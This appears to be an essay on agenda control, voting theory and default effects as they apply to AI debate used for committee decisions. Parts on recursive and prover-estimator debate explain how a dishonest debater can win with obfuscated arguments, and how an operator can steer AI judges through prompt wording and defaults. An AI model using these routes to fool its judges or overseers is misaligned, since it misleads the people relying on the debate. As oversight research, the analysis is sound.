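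The result depends on whether the set of policies is manipulable, meaning that for every policy other than the setter's favourite, there is another that both she and a majority of voters strictly prefer to it. Ali and colleagues consider a finite list of policies with no ties in anyone's ranking. They prove that if the list is manipulable and the number of rounds is at least one less than the number of policies, the setter gets her favourite wherever the group starts. If the list isn't manipulable, there are starting points from which she can't get it.

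The condition fails if the clerk ranks the wall first, buyouts second and the wetlands third. Only the wetlands can beat buyouts, and she likes the wetlands less, so once the committee has chosen buyouts, she can't move it to an option she prefers.

It also fails when a policy varies in only one way. Suppose the committee is choosing the height of the wall. The middle member wants three metres and the clerk wants six. If the current plan is four metres, a majority will reject anything higher and the clerk won't propose anything lower.

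With two dimensions, the condition fails whenever the clerk's ideal lies outside the area spanned by the members' ideal points. In the budget example, a clerk who wants $42 million of spending can get it from members who look only at the current vote, but not always from far-sighted members. With three or more dimensions, the condition almost always holds, even when the members broadly agree and the clerk wants something extreme. A clerk who can't get the outcome she wants can therefore gain by adding another issue to the package, even one the committee has already settled in her favor.

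If the group can also redistribute money among its members, the clerk can manipulate the outcome for any set of policies, and three rounds are enough to do so under majority rule. This is because the clerk can always offer to take something from one member and share it among the others.

The setter also needs a deadline. Ali and colleagues note that she has much less power in models where the group can reconsider its votes indefinitely. The clerk therefore gains from insisting that the committee finish by Friday.

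In an AI debate, either an official, such as the committee's chair, or a program could pick the next debate after each verdict. Adapting the schedule can be useful, for example to skip a debate whose result is obvious or to return to a policy after new evidence comes in. But an official who wants a particular result has to guess how the members would vote on debates that haven't happened. Feld and colleagues list the need to know this among the practical limits on agenda control. A program that had read every member's questions and past verdicts might guess much better.

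The theorem doesn't directly apply to a program that favours no policy and is instructed to schedule whichever debate the committee would learn most from. The danger comes from an operator who favours a policy, or from instructions that indirectly favour some policies, such as a rule to look for the cheapest plan that can win a majority.

Unlike the setter in the model, a program can also commit to future proposals. The clerk who ranks the wetlands third and is stuck at buyouts would like to propose the wall and threaten to propose the wetlands next if it fails. The buyout bloc would then accept the wall to avoid the wetlands. The threat isn't credible from the clerk, because members know she would rather keep buyouts than carry it out. But they have to take it seriously if a published program will automatically propose the wetlands when the wall fails. Publishing the program lets members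 see how it picks debates, but in this case it also lets the clerk get the wall.

### How common cycles are

*Agenda manipulation*, a post on the forum LessWrong, takes McKelvey's theorem to mean that cycles are abundant and that agendas can almost always be manipulated. However, researchers have found very few cycles in elections. The political scientist Gerry Mackie, in *Democracy Defended* (2003), re-examined the best-known historical examples and argued that nearly all were mistaken.

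The largest recent study, *On the prevalence of Condorcet's paradox* (Barbaro and Kurella, 2025), supports him. It used surveys from 253 national elections in 59 countries, in which people rated up to nine parties or candidates. Barbaro and Kurella turned the ratings into rankings and compared every pair of parties or candidates. None of the 212 parliamentary elections had a cycle that left it without a Condorcet winner. Among the 41 presidential elections, only Peru's in 2011 did, and that cycle disappeared when they corrected for groups of voters the survey had under-represented.

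Cycles sometimes occur in large electorates. Kurrild-Klitgaard (2001), in *An Empirical Example of the Condorcet Paradox of Voting in a Large Electorate*, found one in a poll that asked Danes whom they wanted as prime minister. Adrian Van Deemen concluded in a 2014 survey of the research that the practical importance of cycles was still unsettled, largely because there was little good data. Newer evidence makes it fairly clear that cycles are rare in national elections.

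*BallotRank* (Todd and Volić, 2026) reports that all but two of 538 ranked-choice elections in the United States had a Condorcet winner, but only 73.62% of 22,309 internet polls did. Some of the polls without a Condorcet winner will have had ties instead of cycles, and ties are more likely when few people vote. Still, a committee of nine choosing among policies may have more in common with some of the internet polls than with a national election.

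Cycles are probably rare in elections because voters' opinions aren't random. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) proves that, if three or more people rank the options at random, the chance of at least one cycle approaches 1 as the number of options grows. Real voters mostly place parties along one or two lines, such as left and right. If everyone agrees on the order of the options along one line, and each person likes an option less the further it is from their favourite, their preferences are single-peaked. An odd number of voters with single-peaked preferences and no ties can't produce a cycle.

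Some policy choices have no such structure. Suppose the town has $30 million to divide among three neighbourhoods, each with three members on the committee who want as much as possible for their own. Somebody can always propose taking money from one neighbourhood and splitting it between the other two, and the proposal will pass 6 to 3. For example, an even split of $10 million each will lose to a proposal that gives two neighbourhoods $15 million each and the third nothing. So the election evidence is reassuring about a choice between a few familiar policies, but much less so about dividing a budget.

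Another objection is that discussion could remove a cycle. Christian List, Robert Luskin, James Fishkin and Iain McLean (2013) compared people's rankings before and after deliberative polls, which are weekend meetings like the one Luskin and colleagues held before Australia's referendum. The rankings became closer to single-peaked, especially on less prominent issues and among people who had learned the most.

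In the flood example, each of the three active policies is some bloc's third choice, but on a line the middle option can't be anyone's last choice. Suppose discussion convinces the members that the real issue is how much land to give the river. The wall gives it the least, buyouts give it the most, and the wetlands are in the middle. The buyout bloc would then have a reason to prefer the wetlands to the wall. If it swapped those two in its ranking, the cycle would disappear and the wetlands would win in any order of debates.

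A series of AI debates might not have the same effect. People at a deliberative poll discuss all the options together, and nobody has the job of making one win. A debater who is losing the argument about land has good reason to bring up another issue, such as cost or fairness to tenants. These points may be important, and the committee should hear them, but they also give members more ways to disagree about where the policies fall on a single scale, which could make a cycle more likely. As far as I know, nobody has measured whether rankings become more or less single-peaked after AI debates, although it would be easy to ask the judges for full rankings before and after.

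Order can also matter without a cycle, because people trade votes. *Agenda Control and Reciprocity in Sequential Voting Decisions* (Fischbacher and Schudy, 2020) reports an experiment in which committees of three voted on three separate proposals, any number of which could pass. Each proposal gave one member six points and took two from each of the others, so purely selfish members should have rejected all three. Instead, members often supported an early proposal in the hope that its beneficiary would return the favour. Chairs who could set the order took advantage of this by putting their own proposal first, and the other members punished them only weakly. The best place is usually last, however, when the proposals are rival policies.

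### When one official decides

If a single official judges the debates, there are no majority votes to form a cycle. A mayor who ranks the wetlands first, the wall second and buyouts third will choose the wetlands whatever the order of the debates, as long as she keeps the same ranking and applies it without mistakes. This is a good reason to worry less about the order when advice goes to one person.

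But her ranking may not be so stable. She might care equally about safety, cost and keeping families in their homes, and in each debate choose whichever policy is better on two of the three. If she ranks the policies on these criteria as the three blocs do, she will prefer the wall to the wetlands, the wetlands to buyouts and buyouts to the wall. The policy that enters last will win again. She could avoid this by giving each policy an overall score, but a series of two-sided debates doesn't require her to. If each pair comes up only once, she may never notice the inconsistency.

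Even a mayor with a perfectly consistent ranking can make mistakes about which policy fits it best. Suppose the wetlands really are the best of four policies by her own standards, and that she recognises this in 70% of debates, about the accuracy of the judges who heard the COVID-19 debates. Where they enter the series of three debates determines how many they have to win:

| When the wetlands enter | Debates to win | Chance of winning overall |
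|---|---|---|
| First debate | 3 | 34% |
| Second debate | 2 | 49% |
| Last debate | 1 | 70% |

These figures assume that her mistakes are independent. If she makes the same mistake about the wetlands in every debate, their place in the order matters less. But a clerk who wants the wetlands can roughly double their chances by putting them last, and one who opposes them can put them in the first debate and justify it by saying that some option had to go first.

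## What happens if the proposal loses

Sometimes a committee holds just one debate, on whether to adopt a proposal or keep the default. The framer's proposal then only has to beat the default, so the worse the default is, the more she can ask for.

*Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo* (Romer and Rosenthal, 1978) models votes on public spending. The framer wants to spend as much as possible and makes voters one take-it-or-leave-it offer. She may be sincere, like a school superintendent who believes the community needs better schools. If the voters refuse, spending goes to a level the law has already fixed, such as zero or last year's budget.

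### How much the framer can get

Suppose each member of the flood committee has an ideal level of spending and prefers whichever of two amounts is closer to it. The default is q, and the clerk proposes a larger amount, x. A member whose ideal is exactly halfway between them, at (q + x)/2, doesn't mind which one wins, and everyone with a higher ideal votes for the proposal. It therefore passes if the ideal of the median member, m, is above the halfway point:

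(q + x)/2 < m

or

x < 2m − q

If the median member wants to spend $50 million and the default is $30 million, the clerk can get almost $70 million. If the default is $10 million, she can get almost $90 million. She can't get any increase if the default is already $50 million or more.

Suppose the nine members' ideal budgets are $20, $30, $40, $45, $50, $55, $60, $70 and $80 million. With a default of $10 million, the clerk proposes $89 million and wins by 5 to 4. Seven of the nine would rather spend $50 million than $89 million, but that isn't an option. The median member votes yes because $89 million is $39 million above her ideal of $50 million, while the default is $40 million below it. Her vote isn't a mistake, so a better debate wouldn't change it.

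The exact formula depends on members caring only about distance from their ideal, but Romer and Rosenthal prove the general result under a weaker assumption, that each voter likes an amount less the further it moves from her ideal in either direction. As long as the default is below the median ideal, lowering it never reduces what the framer can get and may increase it.

One example is a highway department that wants to replace an old bridge. If a new bridge is worth building, its best size shouldn't depend on the condition of the old one. But the worse the old bridge is, the more expensive a replacement the voters will accept. If it is bad enough, they will approve a bridge so expensive that every one of them would prefer a cheaper one. A department that understood this would have a reason to neglect its bridges.

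The same reasoning led Romer and Rosenthal to criticise a reform meant to save money. In the 1970s, the US Congress considered requiring reviews of federal programmes every few years as if their budgets started from zero. Zero is a terrible default for a programme that most legislators would hate to lose. Unless Congress reviewed each budget carefully, the agency running it could use the threat of closure to get more money than before.

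In their model, the framer has to accept the default that the law gives her, but the clerk of an AI debate might write both the default and the proposal. If she writes that the town will spend nothing on floods unless the proposal wins, she can get almost $100 million. She can also choose not to hold the debate if she likes the default.

### School budgets in Oregon

Oregon was a good place to test the model because its school districts had very different defaults. Without voter approval, a district could spend no more than an amount based largely on its finances in 1916, plus 6% a year. In many districts, this default was zero.

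Ladha, Romer and Rosenthal (1982), in *If at First You Don't Succeed*, studied 111 districts that voted on budgets for the 1971–72 school year. They estimated that a district needed about $211 per student to keep its schools open. Districts with defaults just below this threshold proposed budgets 14.3% higher than those just above it. The estimate is imprecise, with a standard error implying a range of roughly 4% to 25%.

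Among districts above the threshold, however, proposals tended to rise with the default, while the simple formula predicts that they would fall. A later version of the theory, in which the framer can't predict who will vote, allows for either result. The data are therefore better evidence that a threat to close the schools is powerful than that the formula is correct.

Some Oregon districts had closed their schools for several months after voters rejected a budget, so the threat of closure was real. All 111 districts in the study eventually passed a budget, though 42 needed more than one vote. Only 10 of those 42 cut their second proposal by more than 2%. Ladha and colleagues suggest that some people changed their votes, or turned out for the first time, as closure became more likely.

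Voters also seem to have misjudged the default. The state gave districts an average of about $229 per student whether or not voters approved the budget, but they voted as if this money didn't exist. If they had known about it, nearly every district would have been above the threshold. A debate could have helped, because the side defending the default would have had a strong reason to mention the state's money.

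The strongest evidence comes from a change in Oregon law. From 1987 to 1990, a district whose voters rejected a budget could still spend at least as many dollars as the year before. Corcoran, Romer and Rosenthal, in *The twilight of the setter*, found that this "safety net" sharply limited districts' ability to win large budgets by threatening voters with the default. Differences between rich and poor districts are a less likely explanation for this result, because the law changed the default for all of them.

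Not every framer uses this power fully. *Political Markets, Property Tax Referenda, and Local School Spending* (Stevens and Mason, 1996) found that large Oregon school districts used low defaults and implied threats of closure to get more money than voters wanted to spend. *Economic Incentives and Political Institutions* (1992) reports that among 544 New York districts, the large ones behaved more like budget maximisers and the small ones proposed budgets closer to what the median voter wanted. The model also assumes a single framer with no competition, which Rosenthal concedes in *The Setter Model* (1990) is an "enormous, restrictive structure" to put on politics. The clerk of an AI debate may fit that assumption better than most politicians, since nobody else can submit a resolution.

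### When members don't know what the proposal contains

The limit of 2m − q protects the committee only if its members know how much they are voting to spend. *Busy Voters, Agenda Control, and the Power of Information* (Lupia, 1992) studies voters who know the default but can't tell what the proposal would do. The framer, who knows everything, does best by proposing her own favourite policy, because voters who can't see the proposal's contents wouldn't notice if she moderated it.

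Suppose the clerk wants to spend $120 million and buries that figure in a 400-page contract. If the members knew the figure, they would reject the contract, since $120 million is well above $90 million. If they assume that clerks usually propose about $60 million, they will accept it, and the town will end up further from the median member's $50 million than if it had kept the default. They could also make the opposite mistake and reject a sensible plan because they expected a wasteful one. In both cases, they vote based on what they expect of clerks rather than on the actual proposal.

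Lupia describes two kinds of information that can help voters who won't read the contract. One is a visible cost of making a proposal. If everyone knows that the clerk would make a proposal only to move spending by more than $40 million, then a proposal to raise it from $10 million must be for more than $50 million. A member whose ideal is below $30 million can safely vote no without reading the contract. In California in 1988, getting a successful initiative onto the ballot cost an average of $755,000, so voters could at least infer that somebody wanted a substantial change.

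Lupia tested this with small groups in a laboratory. In 55% of trials without a cost, the group got the outcome that an informed majority would have chosen. That rose to 86% with a cost, close to the 92.5% for groups that knew everything. But whenever the framer made no proposal, Lupia automatically counted the default as the right outcome. There were 246 votes in the 40 trials without a cost and only 289 in the 80 trials with one, which suggests that many framers made no proposal. The share of individual votes that matched what an informed person would have chosen rose much less, from 67% to 73%.

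AI may weaken this signal by making proposals easy to write, as the rise in AI-written amendments at the European Parliament suggests. A committee could counter this by allowing each framer only one proposal a year. But framers would then save their one proposal for a big change, and small, useful improvements would never reach a vote.

The other kind of information is an endorsement. Lupia's endorser, whom everyone knows to be perfectly reliable, says only whether the proposal would spend more or less than the default. Voters who want spending to move in the opposite direction can then safely vote no. In an exit poll on California's 1988 insurance measures, Lupia found that people who knew where prominent groups stood, but little about the measures, voted much like similar people who knew the details.

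The framer still proposes her own favourite because voters can't tell from the endorsement how far she has gone. Lupia shows that she does this even if voters learn exactly what she wants. They can then work out what is in the proposal and always choose correctly between it and the default, but she has no reason to offer them anything better.

### What an opposing debater can add

An AI that argues against the proposal is less trustworthy than Lupia's endorser but much more informative. It is trying to win, so it will attack a good proposal as readily as a bad one. Members therefore learn nothing from the fact that it objects, only from what it can prove. If it points to the page of the contract that gives the price as $120 million, any member can check, and the proposal will fail.

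A clerk who expects this will cut her proposal to just under $90 million before the debate begins. The endorser couldn't make her do that, because a proposal for $90 million and one for $120 million would get the same endorsement. If no one can check the debaters' claims, a trusted endorser would be more useful.

Debate might also help a good proposal pass. Ali, Mihm and Siga (2026), in *The Cherry-Picking Trap*, model a proposer who knows which policies are feasible and picks one to put forward. The responder may be unable to evaluate it, so she has to wonder why he picked it. Their main example has eight feasible policies and a 25% chance that she can evaluate his choice. About 84% of the time, he proposes something that would benefit them both, yet she accepts only 34% of his proposals.

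Her caution is rational. If she always accepted proposals she couldn't evaluate, he would too often propose policies that benefited only him. If she always refused them, he would have no reason to try this, and she would do better to accept. In equilibrium, she accepts about 17% of these proposals, which is just low enough that he mostly avoids proposing policies that benefit only him. The default stays in place two-thirds of the time, even though he usually offers something better.

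Both sides gain when the responder becomes more likely to understand the proposal, until she trusts the proposer enough to accept even when she can't evaluate it. Beyond that point, more scrutiny helps only her. An honest clerk might therefore welcome an opposing AI if it can explain the proposal well enough, since the committee would no longer have to reject plans just because it couldn't understand them.

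But an opponent can only improve the choice between the proposal and the default, not add a third policy. Even after the best-informed debate, the flood committee must choose either $89 million or $10 million. Garrett and McCubbins describe the same problem with local bond measures in *When Voters Make Laws*. Voters may have to choose between overcrowded schools and a bond they can't amend.

When a proposal loses, every group can end up worse off than under another available plan, even if every voter chose correctly. *Vetoes and missed agreements in language-model bargaining* (Ali, 2026) describes an experiment in which three copies of a Qwen model represented three groups. One copy asked for a plan, another chose the single plan to put to a vote, and if anyone voted no, each group got a fallback payoff. In one game, the fallback was worth about 42 points to each group. The second representative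 asked for a plan that paid the three groups 51, 58 and 60, but the proposer offered one that paid 77 to its own group, 33 to the second and 71 to the third. The second representative vetoed it, so all three groups got the fallback, which was worth less to each of them than the plan the second had requested.

In all 60 games, the representative who stood to lose had asked for a plan that would leave every group better off. Ali gave each game to two copies of the proposer, for 120 offers in total. All 37 offers that helped everyone passed, and the representative who would have lost vetoed the other 83. Nobody voted against their own interests, but more than two-thirds of the votes ended in the fallback.

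One of the two proposers in each game also saw how many groups would gain from each plan. This raised the number of agreements that helped everyone from 6 to 31 out of 60. The proposer would have done about as well by picking one of the four plans at random, since two of them helped everyone. The proposer could have done much better by putting the other side's request to a vote.

A committee could instead require the proposer to offer several options. Ali, Mihm and Siga find that a menu of two makes the responder better off in every version of their example with two to ten feasible policies. But with eight or more, the chance that she accepts either option falls from about a third to a quarter. The proposer then has enough policies to offer two that mainly benefit himself, so the responder rejects the whole menu unless she can evaluate it.

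### When the judge is unsure

After a debate on the flood wall, a member may not know whether the town should build it, but she still has to vote. The burden of proof gives a judge in her position a default verdict. Her doubt counts against the wall if its supporters have the burden, and in favour of it if its opponents do.

Courts need a rule of this kind because they can't leave a case undecided. *Challenges for Generative AI in Legal Reasoning* (2025) explains that the rule determines who bears the consequences when nobody can establish a fact. The US Department of Labor used to award benefits to a sick miner when the evidence for and against the claim was evenly balanced. In a 1994 opinion by Justice Sandra Day O'Connor, the Supreme Court struck down this "true doubt" rule because federal law puts the burden of proof on the person asking for an order. After the ruling, a miner could lose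 a case that the same evidence would have won before.

A burden also has a weight, which is how sure the judge must be. Let p be the probability that the proposal is better than the default. If it is better, adopting it gains the town G. If it is worse, adopting it loses L. The town should adopt it when pG is greater than (1 − p)L, or

p > L/(L + G)

Suppose a good wall would gain the town $90 million and a bad one would lose it $30 million. The threshold for voting yes is a 30/120, or 25%, chance that the wall is good. A member who puts that chance at 40% should vote yes, since the expected gain is $18 million. But if the clerk has told members to vote yes only if the wall is more likely than not to be better, that member will vote no. If the two amounts were reversed, the threshold would be 75%, and the clerk's instruction would be too lenient.

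There is a good argument for usually putting the burden on the proposal. If the town waits, it can still build a wall next year, but it can't easily remove one, so L should include the value of keeping the town's options open. The weakness of this argument is that the river may flood in the meantime.

Experiments on AI debate already assign the burden of proof differently, often in a line or two of the judge's prompt. In one of Kenton and colleagues' mathematics prompts, the judge must mark a solution incorrect if it relies on an advanced result without proving it, even if the result is true. Under the prompt in *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win* (2025), the judge must not place a higher burden on either side.

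An undecided judge has no rule to follow if both sides have an equal burden of proof, even though that sounds fairer. An AI judge may then follow its own tendencies, such as favouring "no" or inaction. If one side clearly has the burden, the committee can at least see which side benefits from doubt. However, the debaters will adapt to this rule. If the proposal's side has the burden, its opponent can win by making the members uncertain, without showing that the default is any good.

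### How language models treat a default

Labelling an option as the default can make a language model more likely to choose it. According to *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026), recent experiments suggest that AI agents are more sensitive than people to how designers present a choice.

Montero-Porras, Abels and Lenaerts (2026), in *Prompt framing governs LLM default following in collective-action settings*, tested seven models on two games. In one, four players each decide how many tokens to take from a shared resource, which collapses if they take too many. In the other, they each decide how much to contribute to a project that fails if the total is too small. The prompt included a number that the experimenters had already filled in, and one of four sentences about it. The table shows how much this raised the probability that a model would choose that number, in percentage points:

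| What the prompt said about the number | Taking tokens | Contributing |
|---|---|---|
| It is pre-selected, but you can change it | 52.9 | 41.2 |
| It has been pre-filled, and you may keep it or choose another | 70.3 | 43.3 |
| It is shown by default, and you can select whatever you prefer | 41.5 | 14.9 |
| The system suggests it, but choose the number you prefer | 69.9 | 32.1 |

All four sentences leave the model free to choose, but one had the weakest effect in both games, and by far the weakest in the contribution game. Individual models' responses could vary much more between wordings. When the filled-in number was 26 tokens, which fits no sensible strategy, Qwen3.5-9B chose it with a probability of 27% under the first wording, 90% under the second and fourth, and zero under the third.

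Montero-Porras and colleagues conclude that the wording matters more than the choice of model. That may be slightly overstated, because the models also differed greatly. GPT-5.4 and Gemma 4 hardly responded to the default in the contribution game under any wording, while GPT-5.1 almost always chose 26 tokens in the other game. The results more clearly show that a model can resist a default in one prompt and follow it in another. A committee would therefore have to test its AI judge with the prompt it will use, because a general test of whether the judge is easily influenced isn't reliable.

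The effect may be smaller in a debate. It was weaker when the models had three options instead of 31, and a judge usually has two. The experimenters also turned off reasoning in the GPT models and asked for an immediate answer, while a judge would first read arguments against the default. But an AI advisor that has to recommend a budget must choose from a wide range of numbers, much like the models in the experiment. If the clerk's form already contains $90 million, the advisor may return the same figure, and the committee could mistake it for an independent estimate.

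Telling the model that it is free to choose is only a partial remedy, since it weakened the pull of good defaults as well as bad ones. The clerk can leave the number blank for an advisor. An AI judge needs to know what happens if the proposal loses, but the committee can check the judge as it would for a lean towards "no", by asking for a second verdict with the proposal labelled as the default.

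In Romer and Rosenthal's model, the clerk wants the default to be as bad as possible, so that members will accept almost anything else. A bad default would be less useful to her if an AI judge favoured the default, because the judge might reject her $89 million proposal and leave the town with $10 million. But if she writes the prompt, she can keep the bad default and describe it in the words that make the judge least likely to choose it.

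## Which claims get disputed

Suppose the clerk has been fair so far. She asks the flood committee to choose between the wall and the wetlands, words the question neutrally, and sets a reasonable default. Each debater's case still depends on dozens of claims about rainfall, soil, building costs and the farmland upstream. Each side gets four short statements, so the debaters can dispute only a few of these claims, and the committee has to take the rest on trust.

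The clerk can affect the result by influencing which claims the debaters dispute. She can do this openly, by declaring the flood map an agreed fact, or less visibly, by choosing a rule that steers the debaters towards some claims.

### Who picks the next claim

Existing systems and proposals give this choice to different participants:

| Type of debate | Who picks the claim to dispute | What happens to the other claims |
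|---|---|---|
| KITA AI | Any persona that objects to it | They stand |
| OmouAI | The user or a persona, starting from the user's claim | They keep their scores |
| Routed debate | A random draw | Nobody has to defend them |
| Recursive debate | The opponent of the debater who made it | The judge assumes they are true |
| Prover-estimator debate | The debater who made it | They keep the probabilities the opponent gave them |

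In KITA AI, an objection must quote the argument it attacks, and an unanswered objection counts as conceded. Mayoral-Macau and colleagues have the system put each proposal in a standard form that separates the claim, the evidence, and the assumption linking the two, so objectors can dispute any of the three. But if a debate also limits the number of replies, these rules favor whoever objects most often. If a proposal's opponents raise six objections and its supporters can answer only four, the supporters concede the other two, however weak those objections were.

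In OmouAI, every argument has to connect to the user's claim or to one of the indicators the user chose. When a user enters an argument, the system suggests which existing argument it supports or attacks, and the user confirms or changes the suggestion. This choice affects the claim's final score. In the earlier example, the downstream residents' objection, with a strength of 0.6, attacked the wall directly and left it with a score of 0.6. If the same objection attacks the engineer's supporting argument instead, that argument falls from 0.8 to 0.32, and the wall's score is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.32 = 0.66.

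If the claims to be disputed are drawn at random, nobody chooses them. In *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?*, Qian (2026) had committees of two or three AI models discuss 50 opinion questions. A program called a router decided which member would reply to which earlier contribution, and in the three-member committees it followed a plan drawn at random beforehand. A clerk would find it hard to rig such a draw, but it picks claims regardless of whether they are sound. If one of twenty claims is false and the debaters have time for four, a random draw will include the false one only 20% of the time.

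Recursive debate is based on the idea that a good opponent should do much better than that. One debater splits a claim into smaller claims, the opponent picks one of them, and the first debater splits that one, until they reach a claim the judge can check. The debate about the number of primes below 1,024 worked this way.

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, calculate how little the judge has to read. They use a rule called cross-examination, in which one debater writes out every step of a calculation and the other points to one step that it says is wrong. The judge checks only that step. If each step combines two yes/no values into a third, a calculation with m steps requires the judge to read about

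log₂ m + 3

bits, or yes/no values. The first term tells her which step the opponent is pointing to, and the other three are the step's result and its two inputs. For a calculation with a million steps, she reads 23 bits.

Suppose the debater arguing for the wall writes a thousand-line cost estimate. Under this rule, a committee member has to check only the one line that the opponent disputes. But the opponent can dispute only whether a line follows from its inputs. If the clerk supplied an outdated flood map, every line could follow from its inputs and the total could still be badly wrong.

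### When the opponent can't find the mistake

Recursive debate also works only if the opponent can find the false claim. Suppose the wall has ten sections with ten joints each. Soil records show that the ground is too soft under one of the hundred joints, but not which one, and the committee can afford to drill only one test hole. The debater arguing for the wall claims that the ground is firm under every joint. Its opponent knows this is false, but has to pick a section and then a joint, and has a one in a hundred chance of picking the right one. Otherwise, the drill finds firm ground and the debater wins with a false claim.

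Researchers call this the obfuscated arguments problem. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) illustrates it with the product of two very large primes. A quick test tells both debaters that the number isn't prime. A dishonest debater can still claim that it is prime by splitting the possible factors into ranges and saying that none of the ranges contains one. To pick the range that does, the opponent would have to find a factor, which can take far too long. The problem also arose, unplanned, in earlier experiments.

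Their solution, prover-estimator debate, changes what the opponent has to do. The prover splits the claim into smaller ones, and the estimator, its opponent, estimates the probability that each is true. The prover then picks the claim to examine next, and gains only by showing that the estimator's probability was too high or too low.

It is reasonable to let the prover both split the claim and choose which part to examine, because the estimator no longer has to find the soft ground. The estimator can give each section a 10% chance of containing the bad joint, then give each joint in the chosen section a 1% chance of being the bad one. If the prover picks a joint and drilling finds firm ground there, the estimator was off by only one percentage point. The prover gains almost nothing, and the estimator can still maintain that the wall as a whole will leak.

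The weakness is that an estimator can also cast doubt on a good wall, by giving every part of it a slightly low probability. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore guarantee success for an honest prover only if its argument is stable. Suppose the chance of being wrong about each smaller claim is at most ε. The argument is ρ-stable if the chance that these errors change the conclusion is at most

ρε

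A conclusion with a smaller ρ depends less on any one claim. If two-thirds of studies find that a drug works, the claim that most studies support it has a ρ of 4, because a quarter of the favourable studies would have to be wrong before they stopped being a majority. The claim that all ten sections of a wall are sound has a ρ of 10, because a 1% doubt about each section can add up to a 10% doubt about the wall.

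The protocol rejects a claim if the honest prover can't find a stable argument for it, because the protocol can't distinguish a true claim with an unstable argument from a false one. This is a sensible precaution, but it puts the burden of proof on the prover. A sound wall could lose to the wetlands because its safety depends on many parts, even if they all work. The guarantee also requires splitting each claim into only a few parts at a time, because the computation the estimator may need grows exponentially with the number of parts.

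### Which replies count as answers

A framer can also set rules for which arguments count as replies to others. *Debates and Decisions* (Glazer and Rubinstein, 2001) shows that such rules can help a judge who has very little time, even when the rules look arbitrary.

In Glazer and Rubinstein's model, two debaters know which side each of five equally important criteria favours. The right choice is the one that at least three criteria favour. Debaters can't lie, but the judge has time to hear only two arguments in total. Glazer and Rubinstein look for the rules that lead to the fewest mistakes across the 32 possible ways the criteria can fall.

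If only one debater speaks, the best rule makes four mistakes. If both speak at the same time, it makes five. The best result, three mistakes, comes from letting one debater speak first and the other reply. If the flood committee's five criteria were safety, cost, homes, farmland and speed, it could use this rule:

| The wall's debater opens with | The wetlands' debater wins only by replying with |
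|---|---|
| Safety | Cost |
| Cost | Homes or speed |
| Homes | Farmland |
| Farmland | Cost or speed |
| Speed | Safety or farmland |

Suppose the wall's debater opens with safety, and its opponent truthfully replies that the wetlands are better for homes. The wall wins, even though both arguments are equally important, because the opponent would have mentioned cost if that could have won the debate. The judge infers from the opponent's silence on cost that the wall is also cheaper, and two known advantages out of five make it likely that the wall is the better choice.

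People seem to feel that some replies answer an argument better than others. Glazer and Rubinstein asked 38 students to imagine arguing that education had improved in most of the world's capitals, against an opponent who had just shown that it had got worse in Bangkok. The students could reply with an improvement in Manila, Mexico City, Cairo or Brussels. Half chose Manila, the closest to Bangkok, although distance has nothing to do with the question.

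However, rules that seem natural aren't necessarily good. Glazer and Rubinstein also consider a rule that a speaker must answer an argument about a Far Eastern city with one about another Far Eastern city, and an argument about any other city with one about a city outside the Far East. This rule leads to seven mistakes, more than the best rule with only one speaker. The clerk could easily defend a similar rule, such as "answer an argument about money with another argument about money", as keeping the debate relevant. If the wetlands cost more but are better in most other ways, that rule would favor the wall.

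Glazer and Rubinstein also describe a debate that never reaches the wrong outcome in their model. One debater names three criteria that it claims, without proof, favour its side. The other wins only if it can prove that one of the three favours its own side. This works for the same reason as cross-examination and has the same weakness of needing an opponent who knows which claim is false.

### Premises or the conclusion

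The flood committee could also debate the reasons for the wall instead of the wall itself. Suppose three legislators agree that the town should build the wall only if it will hold and the town can afford it. After hearing the evidence, they reach these judgments:

| | Will the wall hold? | Can the town afford it? | Should the town build it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| First legislator | Yes | Yes | Yes |
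| Second legislator | Yes | No | No |
| Third legislator | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

If the debaters dispute the two premises and the legislators vote on each, they will find that the wall will hold and that the town can afford it. By their own standard, the town should then build it. If the debaters dispute the conclusion, the legislators will reject the wall by 2 to 1. The clerk can get either result by choosing which claims they vote on, without changing the options, the default or anyone's opinion.

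Neither procedure is always better. Suppose each legislator has a 70% chance of judging each premise correctly, and all their mistakes are independent. If the wall will hold and the town can afford it, the town builds it 61% of the time when the legislators vote on the premises, and 49% when they vote on the conclusion. But if the wall will hold and the town can't afford it, the town wrongly builds it 17% of the time when they vote on the premises, and 11% when they vote on the conclusion. So a clerk who wants the wall would prefer a vote on the premises whether or not the wall is a good idea.

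*Judgment aggregation and agenda manipulation* (Dietrich, 2016) gives a similar example about a central bank. The chair wants the board to predict inflation, but most members don't expect any. He removes "prices will rise" from the agenda and replaces it with "the economy will grow" and "growth will cause inflation". A different majority accepts each new claim, and together the two claims commit the board to predicting inflation.

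Dietrich then asks whether another voting rule could prevent this. He considers rules that always give the group a consistent yes or no on every claim, whatever the members think, and defines three kinds of protection against a framer who changes the list of claims:

- Basic protection means that the group's judgment on a listed claim doesn't depend on which other claims are on the list.
- Full protection extends this to everything that follows from the group's judgments, including claims nobody voted on. This would stop the central bank's chair.
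- Focal protection covers only the claims, listed or implied, that every member accepts.

He proves that full protection is practically impossible. If the list has more than one claim, the only rules that provide it are dictatorships, which always adopt the same member's judgments, and constant rules, which give the same answers whatever the members think.

Basic protection is sometimes possible, but it can have strange results. The three legislators could agree to accept a claim only if all of them accept it. They would then reject both premises and the wall, so the clerk would gain nothing by choosing whether to ask about the premises or the conclusion. But each legislator believes that at least one premise is true, so they would unanimously say yes if the clerk asked them that, even though the group's other judgments imply that both premises are false.

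This rule lacks focal protection. Dietrich proves that, for almost every list of three or more claims, any rule with both basic and focal protection is a dictatorship if it adopts the members' judgments when they agree on everything. The exception is a list in which each claim implies the next, such as "the wall will cost at most $50 million" and "the wall will cost at most $60 million". Majority voting works well for such lists.

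The theorem shows that a framer can sometimes change the result, but not how often. If the legislators mostly agree on whether the wall will hold, choosing between the premises and the conclusion may make no difference. On the other hand, Dietrich assumes that members hold the same opinions whatever is on the list. In an AI debate, the legislators will hear much more evidence about the claims the debaters dispute, so the clerk's choice could also change what they think.

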